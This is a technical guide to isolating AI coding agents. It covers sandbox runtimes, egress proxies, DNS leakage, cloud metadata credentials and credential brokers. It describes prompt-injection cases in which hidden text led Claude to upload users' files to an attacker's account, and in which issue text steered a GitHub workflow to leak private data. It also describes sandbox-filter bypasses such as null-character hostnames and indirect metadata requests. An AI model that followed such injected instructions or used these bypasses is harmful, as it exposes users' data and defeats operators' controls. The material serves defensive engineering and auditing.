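Podala Narasimha finds that the major providers differ most in their sandbox runtimes. Google offers a managed version of gVisor and can keep sandboxes ready to start in under a second. Microsoft offers Kata, selected with the name `kata-vm-isolation`, on machines that run Azure Linux. Amazon had no managed equivalent in late 2026, so its customers had to install and update gVisor or Kata themselves.

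An auditor can check whether the chosen runtime is in use by running `uname -r` inside the sandbox and on the host. In an ordinary container, the command prints the host's kernel version. Under gVisor it prints gVisor's own kernel version, and in a Kata guest it prints the guest's kernel version, which normally differs from the host's.

### Whether people use the boundary

A strong sandbox protects only the people who use it. *SideKernel* includes a survey of 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were running an agent in an isolated environment at the time, seven had stopped and 35 had never done so. Of those 35, 21 had not considered it and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

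The sample was small and came partly from the researcher's own contacts. A third of the agent users worked in security, so sandbox use among developers in general is probably lower. But seven of the 35 said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient, so some people counted as non-users may have had protection. The survey is better evidence of what annoys users than of how many run a sandbox.

Among the 33 current and former users, eight complained about having to set up their tools and logins again, eight about network ports and seven about sharing files. SideKernel, a virtual-machine sandbox for Macs, addresses these complaints by mounting the current folder automatically, copying the user's Claude Code skills and plugins into the guest, and making servers that start in the guest available on the host. The researcher compared it with four other sandboxes in 23 tests, each checking for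 a feature. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. Because the researcher built SideKernel and chose the tests, the results are more useful as a list of features than as a ranking. The tests don't measure security, and SideKernel has had no formal security review.

Some of the conveniences weaken the boundary. Mounting the current folder exposes its `.env` file and lets the agent delete the user's work. Automatic port forwarding could expose a malicious server to programs on the host. These risks may be acceptable if the alternative is no sandbox, but a builder should let users keep secret files out of the mounted folder. A Linux guest can't run native Mac applications, so a developer testing one would need Seatbelt or a macOS virtual machine.

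### Matching the situation to the boundary

Every choice in this table assumes a filtered environment and no unnecessary credential files.

| Situation | Suitable boundary | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A developer supervises an agent in a familiar project | bubblewrap or Seatbelt | Deny the home directory and prevent unsandboxed retries |
| An agent works unattended or in unfamiliar repositories | Virtual machine on the developer's computer, or a separate computer | Share only the project and review changes before the host runs them |
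| A desktop agent serves people who can't judge shell commands | Full virtual machine for the code, with the agent loop outside | Treat everything that comes from the guest as hostile |
| An internal tool analyses a team's trusted spreadsheets | Hardened container | Use a fixed image and update the host's kernel promptly |
| A public service runs short Python scripts for many customers | gVisor, with a new sandbox for each session | Test the required libraries and keep valuable keys on other machines |
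| A public service compiles software, runs databases or needs unusual system calls | Firecracker or Kata, with one virtual machine per session | Check for hardware virtualisation and update both kernels |
| An agent builds images from Dockerfiles it finds | Virtual machine with its own Docker service | Never mount the host's Docker socket |
| An agent builds and tests native Mac applications | Seatbelt or a macOS virtual machine | Check that the required Apple tools work inside it |

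## Controlling where the code can connect

If a container or virtual machine has open network access, code inside it can send out any credential it reads. Rules that restrict outgoing connections, known as egress control, can prevent this, as they would have in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

### No network, listed domains or rules on requests

The strictest choice is no network access, which bubblewrap's `--unshare-all` and Docker's `--network none` both provide. It suits a tool that analyses uploaded spreadsheets with packages already in its image. Code that needs other packages can often run offline too, if they are installed first. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this arrangement for Codex's cloud service, where a setup phase installs dependencies over the network and the agent then works offline by default. A builder who copies it should keep credentials and user data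 out of the setup phase, because a malicious package can run code during installation.

A domain allowlist lets the code connect only to named hosts. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three starting lists for cloud environments: one is empty, one includes common sources of dependencies, and one allows everything. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has a firewall with a similar list of dependency sources. According to GitHub's *customize the agent firewall*, the firewall always allows some hosts that Copilot needs to work with GitHub, and it adds a warning to the pull request when it blocks a connection.

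Rules on individual requests can also restrict what the code does at an allowed host. A web request has a method, such as `GET` to fetch data or `POST` to send it. Codex's cloud environments can permit only `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`, and its "limited" mode does the same on a developer's machine. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that this mode also turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, because the proxy can't tell whether traffic inside an encrypted SOCKS5 tunnel only reads data.

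Restricting HTTP methods stops large uploads, but a `GET` request can still carry a short key in its URL. The risk depends on who can read the destination's logs. For a public package index, the operator can read them, but an ordinary attacker usually can't.

### One request through a proxy

Suppose code in Claude Code's Linux sandbox calls `requests.get("https://pypi.org/simple/")`. Anthropic's sandbox handles the request in five steps:

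1. The code has no direct route out. It runs in a network namespace with no connection to the machine's network, and a relay takes its traffic to a proxy outside the sandbox.
2. The `requests` library finds the proxy's address in `HTTPS_PROXY` and asks the proxy to connect to `pypi.org`.
3. The proxy checks the hostname against the denied and allowed domains. If the name is on neither list, the user's settings determine whether to ask the user, consult a classifier or refuse.
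4. The proxy looks up the name's numeric address. It refuses to connect if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the machine itself or a cloud provider's metadata service.
5. The proxy connects and passes data in both directions. The code and `pypi.org` encrypt their traffic, so the proxy sees neither the page requested nor the reply.

The address check is necessary because a domain's owner decides which address its name resolves to. An attacker who controls an allowed name could point it at an unprotected service on the host. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. A builder's own proxy should connect to the exact address it checked, because a second lookup may return a different one. Sandlock's supervisor avoids the same kind of flaw by copying addresses.

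Claude Code lets an allowed domain name resolve to a private address on a company network, where an internal package server might be. Codex is stricter, because OpenAI's sample configuration blocks private addresses unless the user allows an exact address or turns on `allow_local_binding`. Claude Code also skips its address check when it forwards traffic to a corporate proxy, because that proxy looks up the names, so the proxy needs its own rule to block local addresses.

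### Proxy variables and the direct route

Variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` tell cooperative programs where the proxy is, but they don't force any program to use it:

```python
import os, urllib.request as u

os.environ["HTTPS_PROXY"] = "http://127.0.0.1:9"    # nothing listens here
for opener in (u.build_opener(), u.build_opener(u.ProxyHandler({}))):
    try:
        print(opener.open("https://example.com", timeout=5).status)
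    except OSError as error:
        print("failed:", error)
```

The first attempt follows the variable and fails. The second ignores it and prints `200` on an ordinary machine with a direct connection. Both attempts fail inside a proper sandbox.

Closing the direct route also breaks legitimate programs that ignore the variables. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox, even to an allowed host, and neither can anything that uses UDP. Anthropic suggests running the command outside the sandbox, which gives it the user's full access. For a code tool, a relay that connects only to one database address and port exposes much less.

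The bubblewrap and Docker launchers shown earlier already close the direct route. To add a proxy, the launcher can share a single Unix socket on which the proxy listens and start a small relay inside the sandbox. In Kubernetes, a network policy can limit every pod in the sandbox namespace to the proxy:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata: {name: proxy-only, namespace: agent-sandboxes}
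spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: egress}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: proxy}
    ports: [{protocol: TCP, port: 3128}]
```

The policy doesn't allow DNS lookups, so `HTTPS_PROXY` must contain the proxy's IP address. Kubernetes accepts the policy even if the cluster's network plugin doesn't enforce it, so an auditor has to test it from inside a pod.

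Codex's proxy is a separate feature, and the sample configuration lists it as off by default. An auditor who finds `network_access = true` should check that the proxy is also on.

### Matching hostnames

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two flaws in how Claude Code applied its domain list. In CVE-2025-66479, the sandbox treated a setting meant to block all traffic as permission to connect anywhere. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025. In the second, the filter approved a hostname because of its ending, but the operating system read only the part before a null character in the middle and connected to a different host.

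Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had found the second flaw itself and released a fix in version 2.1.88 on 31 March 2026, three days before the researcher Aonan Guan reported the flaw. Guan says 2.1.90 was the first fixed version and objects that Anthropic neither assigned a CVE number nor mentioned the flaw in its release notes. Users who had relied on the filter were therefore not told that it had been flawed.

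A proxy can avoid both mistakes by rejecting unusual characters and allowing nothing when the lists are empty:

```python
import re

def approve(host, exact=frozenset(), parents=frozenset()):
    name = host.lower().rstrip(".")
    if re.fullmatch(r"[a-z0-9-]+(\.[a-z0-9-]+)+", name):
        if name in exact or any(name.endswith("." + p) for p in parents):
            return name
    raise PermissionError("host not allowed")
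```

The proxy must use the returned name for the lookup and the connection, so that it connects to the host it approved. The added dot stops `notexample.com` from matching `example.com`.

Wildcard rules differ between products. In Codex, `*.example.com` covers only subdomains, `**.example.com` also covers `example.com` itself, and `*` covers every public host that no rule denies. Using a wildcard to allow all of a hosting service's subdomains is risky if the service gives each customer a subdomain, because an attacker can become a customer.

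Claude Code's list can also grow without anyone editing it. If a user answers a network prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code allows that host in future sessions. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it allows hosts outside the list unless the user has set `strictAllowlist`, available since version 2.1.219, or an administrator has locked the domains.

### The cloud metadata service

A machine rented from a cloud provider can usually request information about itself from a local address, 169.254.169.254. If the owner has attached a role (a set of permissions in the cloud account) to the machine, the response can include temporary credentials for that role. Ordinary programs use this service to avoid storing keys. Model-written code can use it too, so it may get cloud credentials even with an empty environment and no readable key files.

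Amazon's hosted code interpreter, part of its Bedrock AgentCore platform for agents, had this exposure. It runs code in Firecracker virtual machines, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) originally described its "Sandbox" network mode as having no external access. In 2025, Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* showed that code in this mode could still obtain the role's credentials. A text filter rejected programs containing the service's address or a particular path, but missed those that produced the same text indirectly.

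The network mode did not restrict the use of those credentials outside the sandbox. Sonrai Security used them there to call an AWS service that the interpreter couldn't reach.

AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for giving the interpreter a suitable role. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* also warns that any code in the virtual machine can fetch the credentials, whatever the network mode.

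On a machine that the builder controls, the best closure is to block the address for the sandbox. Amazon's container services issue credentials at other addresses that begin with 169.254, so the rule should cover that whole range. If nothing on a virtual server needs the metadata service, the owner can turn it off, as in this command for Amazon's servers:

```sh
aws ec2 modify-instance-metadata-options \
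  --instance-id <instance-id> --http-endpoint disabled
```

Session tokens require a program to request a token with `PUT` and then include it in each later request. This protects web applications that an attacker has tricked into fetching an address, because such applications can seldom make the `PUT` request. It doesn't stop code running on the machine, which can make both requests.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that AgentCore's metadata service answered requests without tokens. Unit 42 considered this a serious risk for the part of AgentCore that runs the agent itself, but only a convenience for code already running in the interpreter. Newly deployed agents have required tokens since 14 February 2026. By default, the code interpreter accepts requests with or without tokens, except in accounts that had not used these services before that date.

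If the code needs no cloud services, the sandbox should have no role. If it does need one, the role should permit very little. AWS's example role can only read and write objects in one storage bucket. BeyondTrust (2026) found that the default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit could read every storage bucket in the account and had full access to the account's stored secrets.

### Leakage through name lookups

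Before a program connects to a host, it looks up the host's address through the Domain Name System (DNS). The query eventually reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner. If hostile code puts a secret into the name it looks up, the owner receives the secret even if a firewall blocks every later connection, and can send instructions back in the reply.

BeyondTrust reported in September 2025 that AgentCore's Sandbox mode still allowed lookups of any public name. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it, and in December decided to change the documentation instead. AWS said publicly that its services were operating as expected and that lookups were enabled so code could use S3, Amazon's storage service. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the leak a month later. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirmed that names outside S3 no longer resolve.

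AWS had recommended its VPC mode, which runs the interpreter in the customer's own private network, to anyone who needed complete isolation. But Gębala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, reported that on 26 April this mode still leaked data through DNS lookups unless the customer added AWS's DNS firewall.

In a builder's own sandbox, the safest arrangement is to give the code no DNS access and let the proxy look up names after it has approved them. This test should fail inside the sandbox:

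```sh
python3 -c 'import socket; print(socket.getaddrinfo("example.com", 443))'
```

SOCKS5 settings can undo this arrangement. The example address in *network proxy*, a description of Codex's proxy, begins with `socks5h`, which makes many programs leave name lookups to the proxy. With plain `socks5`, those programs look up names themselves. OpenAI's *Permissions* also says that SOCKS5 support for UDP is on by default whenever the SOCKS5 listener is enabled. Name lookups normally use UDP, so `enable_socks5_udp` should be set to false for a code tool that doesn't need UDP.

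Code could also send data out through the storage service that AWS kept open. Sonrai Security found that Sandbox mode let code read and write buckets belonging to other organisations, even if the interpreter had no role. This was intended behaviour, since AWS can't know which buckets a customer needs. A customer can prevent this in VPC mode with an endpoint policy that allows access only to named buckets.

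### Files that left through Anthropic's own domain

Anthropic's products had the same weakness at a domain they could not block. In October 2025, Johann Rehberger found that the default network setting for claude.ai's code interpreter, "Package managers only", also allowed `api.anthropic.com`, which accepts file uploads. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he showed that a malicious document could make Claude upload a user's data with the attacker's API key. The file, which could be up to 30 MB, then appeared in the attacker's Anthropic account.

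Rehberger reported this on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the programme's scope. Five days later, it said this had been a mistake and that such flaws were in scope. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January 2026 with the flaw still unfixed. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack on it. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a file that looked like instructions for analysing them. The file contained hidden text with the attacker's key and an instruction for Claude to upload the largest document it could find. Claude did so without asking for approval, and the attacker could then read the document, which included financial figures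 and parts of social security numbers. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but the stronger Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records in another test.

Anthropic explains that the proxy let the request through because its destination was an approved domain. Nothing had broken out of the virtual machine. Cowork can't work without that domain, so Anthropic couldn't remove it from the list.

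Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts and decrypts traffic to its API. This proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, and rejects any other key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from other API requests. However, code that took over the guest system might be able to tamper with a proxy there. A builder who controls the host can run the same check outside the sandbox.

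Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is best understood as a "capability grant". It lets the code use every function the domain offers, including those the builder has never used.

### Checking what each domain permits

Before allowing a domain, a builder should therefore check whether an outsider can receive data through it. Package registries need particular care because many accept uploads as well as downloads. PyPI, Python's public package index, takes uploads at a separate host, `upload.pypi.org`, which the allowlist should leave out. The npm registry uses one host for both. Anthropic warns that `github.com` can also provide a route for stolen data.

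| Destination | Intended use | What else it allows | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Downloading packages | Publishing packages from any account | Permit only `GET`, or use a download-only mirror |
| `github.com` | Fetching source code | Pushing code or posting text to an attacker's repository | Fetch the code before the run, or permit only the paths Git uses for fetching |
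| Amazon S3 | Using one bucket | Writing to other organisations' buckets | Endpoint policy that names the bucket |
| `api.anthropic.com` | Calling the model | Uploading files to any account | Accept only the session's own token |

A rule that permits only `GET` requests stops Git from fetching code over HTTPS, because Git also sends `POST` requests when it fetches. A download-only mirror prevents publishing but can still deliver a malicious package unless somebody controls which packages and versions it holds.

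### Inspecting encrypted traffic

Most of these narrower rules depend on methods, paths or tokens, which HTTPS hides from an ordinary proxy. The proxy can read only the hostname that the code gives it. Many websites share the servers of large delivery networks, so code can name an allowed site to the proxy and then, inside the encrypted connection, ask the shared server for another site. This is called domain fronting. Some delivery networks reject such requests, but the proxy can't detect them.

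An inspecting proxy decrypts traffic by presenting its own certificate in place of the website's. It then reads the request, applies the rules and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. Codex's limited mode blocks HTTPS requests that the proxy can't decrypt. Claude Code's experimental `network.tlsTerminate` setting also decrypts traffic, but only so that the proxy can insert credentials, and it adds no rules on content.

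Inspection takes work to set up and maintain. Every program in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate authority, and many need separate settings, such as `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` for Python's `requests` library and `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` for Node.js. Programs that accept only one particular certificate will fail. On macOS, tools written in Go, such as `gh` and `terraform`, may fail certificate checks inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic offers a setting for use with an inspecting proxy, but it weakens the network isolation.

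The proxy is also a valuable target because it can read every password and document that passes through it. Its logs should leave out request bodies and login headers. The certificate authority's private key must stay outside the sandbox, and other programs on the host should not trust the authority, because anyone who stole the key could impersonate any website to them.

A builder who replaces Claude Code's proxy with a custom one becomes responsible for all the filtering, because Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check no longer apply to traffic sent to the custom proxy. Claude Code has separate ports for web and SOCKS traffic, and sandboxed code can use either. If the builder configures only one port, the built-in proxy remains available on the other.

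Inspecting the traffic to a few domains is often enough. Anthropic's fix decrypts traffic to the company's own API because it matters which account receives a file. A hostname check is usually enough for a host that serves public files and accepts no uploads.

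## Letting code use a credential it cannot read

An environment filter that works will break any program that needs a key. Suppose a user asks an agent to count the open issues in a private GitHub repository. GitHub answers only requests that carry a valid token, so code without one fails, and the builder may be tempted to put the token back. There are four better answers:

1. Pass the code a token that permits little and expires soon.
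2. Let the host process make the call, as a separate tool.
3. Have a credential broker, a program outside the sandbox, add the key to approved requests on their way out.
4. Give the code a placeholder, a worthless stand-in for the key, and have the broker replace it.

These four options are listed roughly from least to most protection for the key. Code can copy a short-lived token, but with the other three the real key never enters the sandbox. A placeholder hides the key no better than a plain broker does, but it works with programs that won't start without a key, and a broker can detect when the placeholder appears in the wrong place. A narrow tool on the host is often better than either at limiting what the code does with the key.

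### Narrow, short-lived tokens

The host process can exchange its own broad credential for a weaker one and pass only that to the code. Amazon's S3 storage makes this easy with presigned URLs:

```python
import boto3
env["REPORT_URL"] = boto3.client("s3").generate_presigned_url(
    "get_object", Params={"Bucket": "sales", "Key": "2026/q3.csv"}, ExpiresIn=300)
```

The launcher runs this with the host's credentials and adds the URL to the code's environment. For five minutes, anyone who has the URL can use it to download that one file, but it grants no other access. For the GitHub task, a GitHub App (an integration with its own identity) can issue a token that grants read access to issues in one repository and expires after an hour.

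*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service give agents a new credential for each operation, with permissions based on the task. An agent fixing a failing test would then have no permission to change the software's release pipeline. OpenAI applies the same principle in its Agents API, where the program that runs the agent's commands receives a key that can only be used to connect environments.

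Claude Cowork also gives its virtual machine a narrow token for one session, which Anthropic can revoke without revoking the user's own login. Cowork's proxy has required this token since the file-upload attack.

Short expiry protects a token that somebody finds later in a log, but it does little against hostile code, which can use a token within a second of reading it. Tying the token to one sandbox helps more. In April 2026, the security company Pluto Security examined Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. Any process in the sandbox could read the network proxy's login token, which was valid for four hours, but the proxy rejected the token when it came from another container. The token's readable contents included the customer's organisation ID and every host the sandbox could reach, which would help an attacker choose where to send data. A random string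 would have worked without exposing this information.

OpenAI says Codex's cloud service makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. This suits credentials needed only during setup, such as the password for a private package server. A builder who copies this arrangement should check that the setup script doesn't save the password in a file the agent's code could read later, such as `pip.conf`.

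### Tools that run on the host

The host process can also make the GitHub call itself. It gives the model a tool for listing issues, sends the request with its own token and returns the result, which the sandboxed code can analyse.

The tool should leave the model as few choices as possible. Ubl and Arora (2026), in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, give the example of an agent that handles support for one customer. Its tool should already be tied to that customer, because prompt injection could change a customer number that the model supplies. The same idea for GitHub looks like this, where `github_get` stands for the host's own request function:

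```python
def issue_tool(token, repository):
    def list_issues(state):
        if state not in ("open", "closed"):
            raise ValueError("state must be open or closed")
        return github_get(token, f"/repos/{repository}/issues?state={state}")
    return list_issues
```

The host calls `issue_tool` when the session starts and gives the model only `list_issues`. The model can't use this tool to read another repository or change anything, whatever an attacker writes in an issue.

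Such a tool runs outside the sandbox with the host's privileges, so the sandbox's limits don't apply to it. Pluto Security advises builders to treat the tool's inputs like requests from the internet. The tools can also run in their own container, a design that GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes for Agentic Workflows, a service that runs agents on repositories. A gateway in a separate container starts the MCP servers and is the only component that holds their credentials. Another proxy holds the authentication tokens for the model, so the agent's container has neither the credentials nor the tokens.

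The drawback is that the builder has to write a tool for every action, and the model's code can't use existing programs that log in on their own. The approach still suits databases, because most database drivers can't use a broker for web requests. The host can run each query from a read-only account.

### Keys added on the way out

A broker lets the code use ordinary libraries. The code sends a request without a key, and the broker recognises the destination, adds the login header and forwards the request. In Cloudflare's sandbox product, the developer writes a short function for a named host, and the function adds the token outside the sandbox.

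The simplest broker has its own address. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare company's system that runs one beside each agent's container. Code that needs the model sends its request to a local port, and the broker adds the API key and forwards the request to Anthropic. This works with any program that lets its user change the service's address, and it doesn't require intercepting encrypted traffic.

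Vercel intercepts the traffic instead, so programs need no new address or proxy settings. Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that a firewall on the host decrypts only requests to the configured domains, using a certificate authority created for that sandbox. The injected header replaces any header of the same name the code has set. This replacement would also have blocked the theft of Cowork users' files, which depended on the code sending an attacker's API key.

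### One GitHub request in Claude Code's mask mode

Many programs check for a key before they send anything, and a placeholder satisfies them. Claude Code's version is called mask mode. As of October 2026, a user who wants to mask a GitHub token needs three settings:

- an entry for `GH_TOKEN` in `sandbox.credentials.envVars`, with the mode `mask` and an `injectHosts` list containing `api.github.com`
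- `api.github.com` in `network.allowedDomains`
- the experimental `network.tlsTerminate`, which lets Claude Code's proxy decrypt traffic

Suppose the model then writes this program:

```python
import os, urllib.request

request = urllib.request.Request(
    "https://api.github.com/repos/acme/shop/issues",
    headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + os.environ["GH_TOKEN"]})
print(urllib.request.urlopen(request, timeout=10).status)
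```

1. Claude Code has created a placeholder for this session and set `GH_TOKEN` to it for sandboxed commands.
2. The program puts the placeholder in its login header and asks the proxy to connect to `api.github.com`.
3. The proxy finds the host among the allowed domains, ends the program's encrypted connection itself and decrypts the request.
4. The host is also in `injectHosts`, so the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token.
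5. The proxy sends the request to GitHub over a second encrypted connection and returns the reply. The program prints `200`.

The proxy has to decrypt the traffic because the placeholder is inside the encrypted part. If the program sends its whole environment to an attacker, the attacker gets the placeholder, which is useless outside this session.

A mask entry can authorise sending a real credential to a server, so Anthropic accepts mask entries and the `tlsTerminate` setting only from the user's own settings, an organisation's managed settings or the command line. Otherwise, a stranger could list their own server under `injectHosts` in a repository's settings and receive the credential.

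Some mistakes in the setup are harmless and others expose the token:

| Missing or wrong part | Result |
|---|---|
| `tlsTerminate` is not set | The placeholder reaches GitHub unchanged and the login fails; `claude doctor` shows a warning |
| The host is in `injectHosts` but not in the allowed domains | The proxy does not insert the token |
| The entry has no `injectHosts` | The proxy inserts the real token in requests to every allowed domain |
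| The entry is only in the repository's settings | Claude Code ignores it |
| The user's settings are excluded at launch | Claude Code drops the mask entries for variables |
| The command runs outside the sandbox | Masking does not apply |

In the last three cases the code will probably receive the real token, because Claude Code otherwise passes on the user's variables. The program works as before, so nobody has a reason to look. An auditor should run the check with a fake token and confirm that a sandboxed command receives a different value.

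Masking replaces the whole value unless the user marks a part of it. For a structured value such as a database address, the user can mask just the password so that programs can parse the rest. Most database drivers still won't connect.

### Masked files

GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, can keep its token in `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml`. Claude Code can mask a file like this too, with an `extract` pattern that marks where the token is. On Linux, sandboxed commands then read a copy with the placeholder in place of the token. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file instead, so `gh` can't log in from inside the sandbox.

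On Linux, a pattern that matches nothing leaves the real file readable by default. Anthropic chose this default for files where the credential may legitimately be absent. But if an update to `gh` changed the file's layout, the pattern would stop matching and sandboxed commands would read the real token. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` blocks the file instead, which is better for any file that may hold a live key. Claude Code already falls back to blocking for directories, wildcard paths, files larger than 8 MiB and files that aren't UTF-8 text.

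Anthropic suggests checking a mask by asking Claude to print the file. If the mask has failed, printing the file puts the real token in the transcript, so this check also needs a fake token.

### Why AWS requests need a new signature

Replacing a placeholder works for GitHub because the token itself travels in the request. A program that calls Amazon Web Services never sends its secret key. It uses the key to compute a signature, and AWS repeats the calculation to check it. In outline, with `secret` as bytes:

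```python
import hmac

def h(key, text):
    return hmac.new(key, text.encode(), "sha256").digest()

k = h(b"AWS4" + secret, "20261205")
for part in ("eu-west-1", "s3", "aws4_request"):
    k = h(k, part)
signature = h(k, string_to_sign).hex()
```

`string_to_sign` includes the time and a hash of the request, which covers its method, path, query, signed headers and normally its body. If `secret` is a placeholder, the signature is wrong, and the request contains no placeholder text for the proxy to replace. The proxy has to discard the signature and compute a new one with the real key.

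Claude Code has done this since version 2.1.221. It recognises such a request by the access key ID, the public half of the credential, which does appear in the request. The user must therefore mask both `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` and `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`. If the user masks only the secret, the proxy doesn't recognise the request, and AWS rejects it.

Three forms can't be signed again:

- Streaming uploads sign the data in pieces, and each signature depends on the one before.
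- Presigned URLs carry the signature in an address that another program may use later.
- SigV4A requests use a different signature method, meant for requests that several AWS regions can accept.

The proxy rejects these if they were signed with a masked credential. The `credentials.sigv4` setting makes it forward them, but only so that the program receives AWS's own error message. A presigned URL that the host creates with the real key still works, so the host can give one to code that needs to move a single file.

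### Designs from other products

| Product | What the code holds | Main limits on the real credential |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the web | A credential for the Git proxy, and the text `proxy-injected` in `GH_TOKEN` | GitHub only; pushes to the current branch; API requests to the session's repositories |
| Claude Cowork | A token for one session | The token's reduced scope; separate revocation |
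| Tracekit Box | A random placeholder | Exact hosts and one header |
| Docker Sandboxes | The text `proxy-managed`, or a generated placeholder | The domains listed for each service |
| Vercel Sandbox | Nothing | Domain, path, method, query and headers |

Claude Code on the web has the narrowest rules because its proxy handles one service and can check what a request does. According to Anthropic, the proxy confirms that a push goes to the session's working branch before attaching the real token. The proxy works at any network level the user chooses, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. A session set to "None" can therefore still write to GitHub, which matters if one of its repositories is public. Users can also accidentally bypass the protection by setting `GH_TOKEN` to a real token.

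Docker's product is more general. Its host-side proxy covers eleven services by name and takes the real values from the operating system's keychain or from a command such as `gh auth token`. Docker's *Manage credentials* lists some exceptions. On a Linux server without a keychain, the secrets go into an ordinary file protected only by file permissions. Add-on packages called kits can declare their own credentials. Kits in the current format need the user's approval for each domain, but kits in the older format don't. A kit can also request the real login token inside the sandbox, so an auditor should search kits for `passthrough: true`.

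The products also differ in where they replace a placeholder. Docker's experimental custom secrets replace it anywhere in a request to a permitted host, which suits services that expect the key in the request's body. But if the service publishes what it receives, as GitHub does with comments, hostile code could put the placeholder in a public post and the proxy would replace it with the real key. Tracekit Box replaces the placeholder in only one header. In Ghosh's test, a server received the real value in the `Authorization` header, and the proxy blocked the same placeholder in another header. Anthropic says Claude Code's replacement happens "inside request contents", so an auditor should test whether that includes the body.

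A service may also repeat a login header in its reply, where the code could read the key. Tracekit Box searches replies from these hosts for the real value, including several encoded forms, and removes it. It asks servers not to compress their replies so that it can search them, and it refuses WebSocket connections to those hosts.

### Evidence that keys stay out

In two studies, researchers tested whether their own broker designs keep keys from the code. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 checks inside the sandbox of their employer, Corvic, and all came out as expected. A request to GitHub succeeded, although the code found no key in its environment, in twelve common file locations or in its own request headers. No key appeared in the responses from three services that repeat back whatever they receive, or in a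 request to an unrelated API.

One connection failed because the broker put the key in the login header instead of the URL, where the service requires it, so the service rejected the request. The failure exposed nothing, but the builder has to set up each service correctly before the code can use it.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) tested a broker of the same name with prompts that asked an agent to reveal an API key. The two systems that gave the agent the key leaked it every time. CapSeal never leaked it, as one would expect, since an agent can't print a key it doesn't have. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a local web request. Another test asked the agent to use its credential for something forbidden, such as a request to the wrong host. None of the systems allowed that, including the two without a broker, so the test gives no evidence that CapSeal's rules reduce misuse.

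### Misuse without theft

While hostile code is running, it can use the broker to do anything the key permits. If the GitHub token can delete a repository, the code can delete one without seeing the token. Ubl and Arora acknowledge this limit in Vercel's own product, which stops code from copying the key but not from making unexpected calls during the run.

Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in an agent system. A user asks for a summary of invoices, a message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the finance tool receives a call with a valid credential. The tool can verify who is calling, but it cannot detect that the payment request came from the message.

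GitHub's Agentic Workflows kept tokens out of the agent's container, but an attacker could still misuse the access those tokens gave. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* summarises a demonstration that the company Noma Security published in July 2026 under the name GitLost. Text in a public issue steered a workflow that could read other repositories, some of them private, and post public comments. An attacker who can steer such a workflow doesn't need the token, because the workflow can fetch the private material and publish it.

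Narrowing a token's scope is the most dependable remedy, because the service enforces the limit even if the broker fails. If a workflow's token can read only the public repository, the workflow has no private data to publish. Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding their vault, and their score for a connection with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15 on a 25-point scale. The scores are their own judgements, but the small improvement makes sense because a broker doesn't reduce what a token may do.

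Expiry and revocation end the misuse, as long as a person or program notices it. On Vercel, the host can replace a running sandbox's rules with `deny-all`, which also stops the sandbox from using any injected key. A host can do this routinely after the step that needs the key finishes.

Rules on individual requests cover what the token's scope cannot express. This check lets code read one repository's issues and comment on them:

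```python
import re

RULES = [("GET", r"/repos/acme/shop/issues(/[0-9]+)?"),
         ("POST", r"/repos/acme/shop/issues/[0-9]+/comments")]

def permitted(method, path):
    return any(method == m and re.fullmatch(p, path) for m, p in RULES)
```

The broker applies this check to the path, without the query, before it adds the token. GitHub's other interface, GraphQL, accepts both reads and changes as `POST` requests to `/graphql`. The check blocks them all, which will break some `gh` commands. Permitting them safely would require examining the request body. CapSeal does this for requests in general, by comparing the body with a fixed structure. CapSeal also limits the number of calls, and *Caging the Agents* describes limits on their rate and size. Such limits slow down bulk theft through a permitted action.

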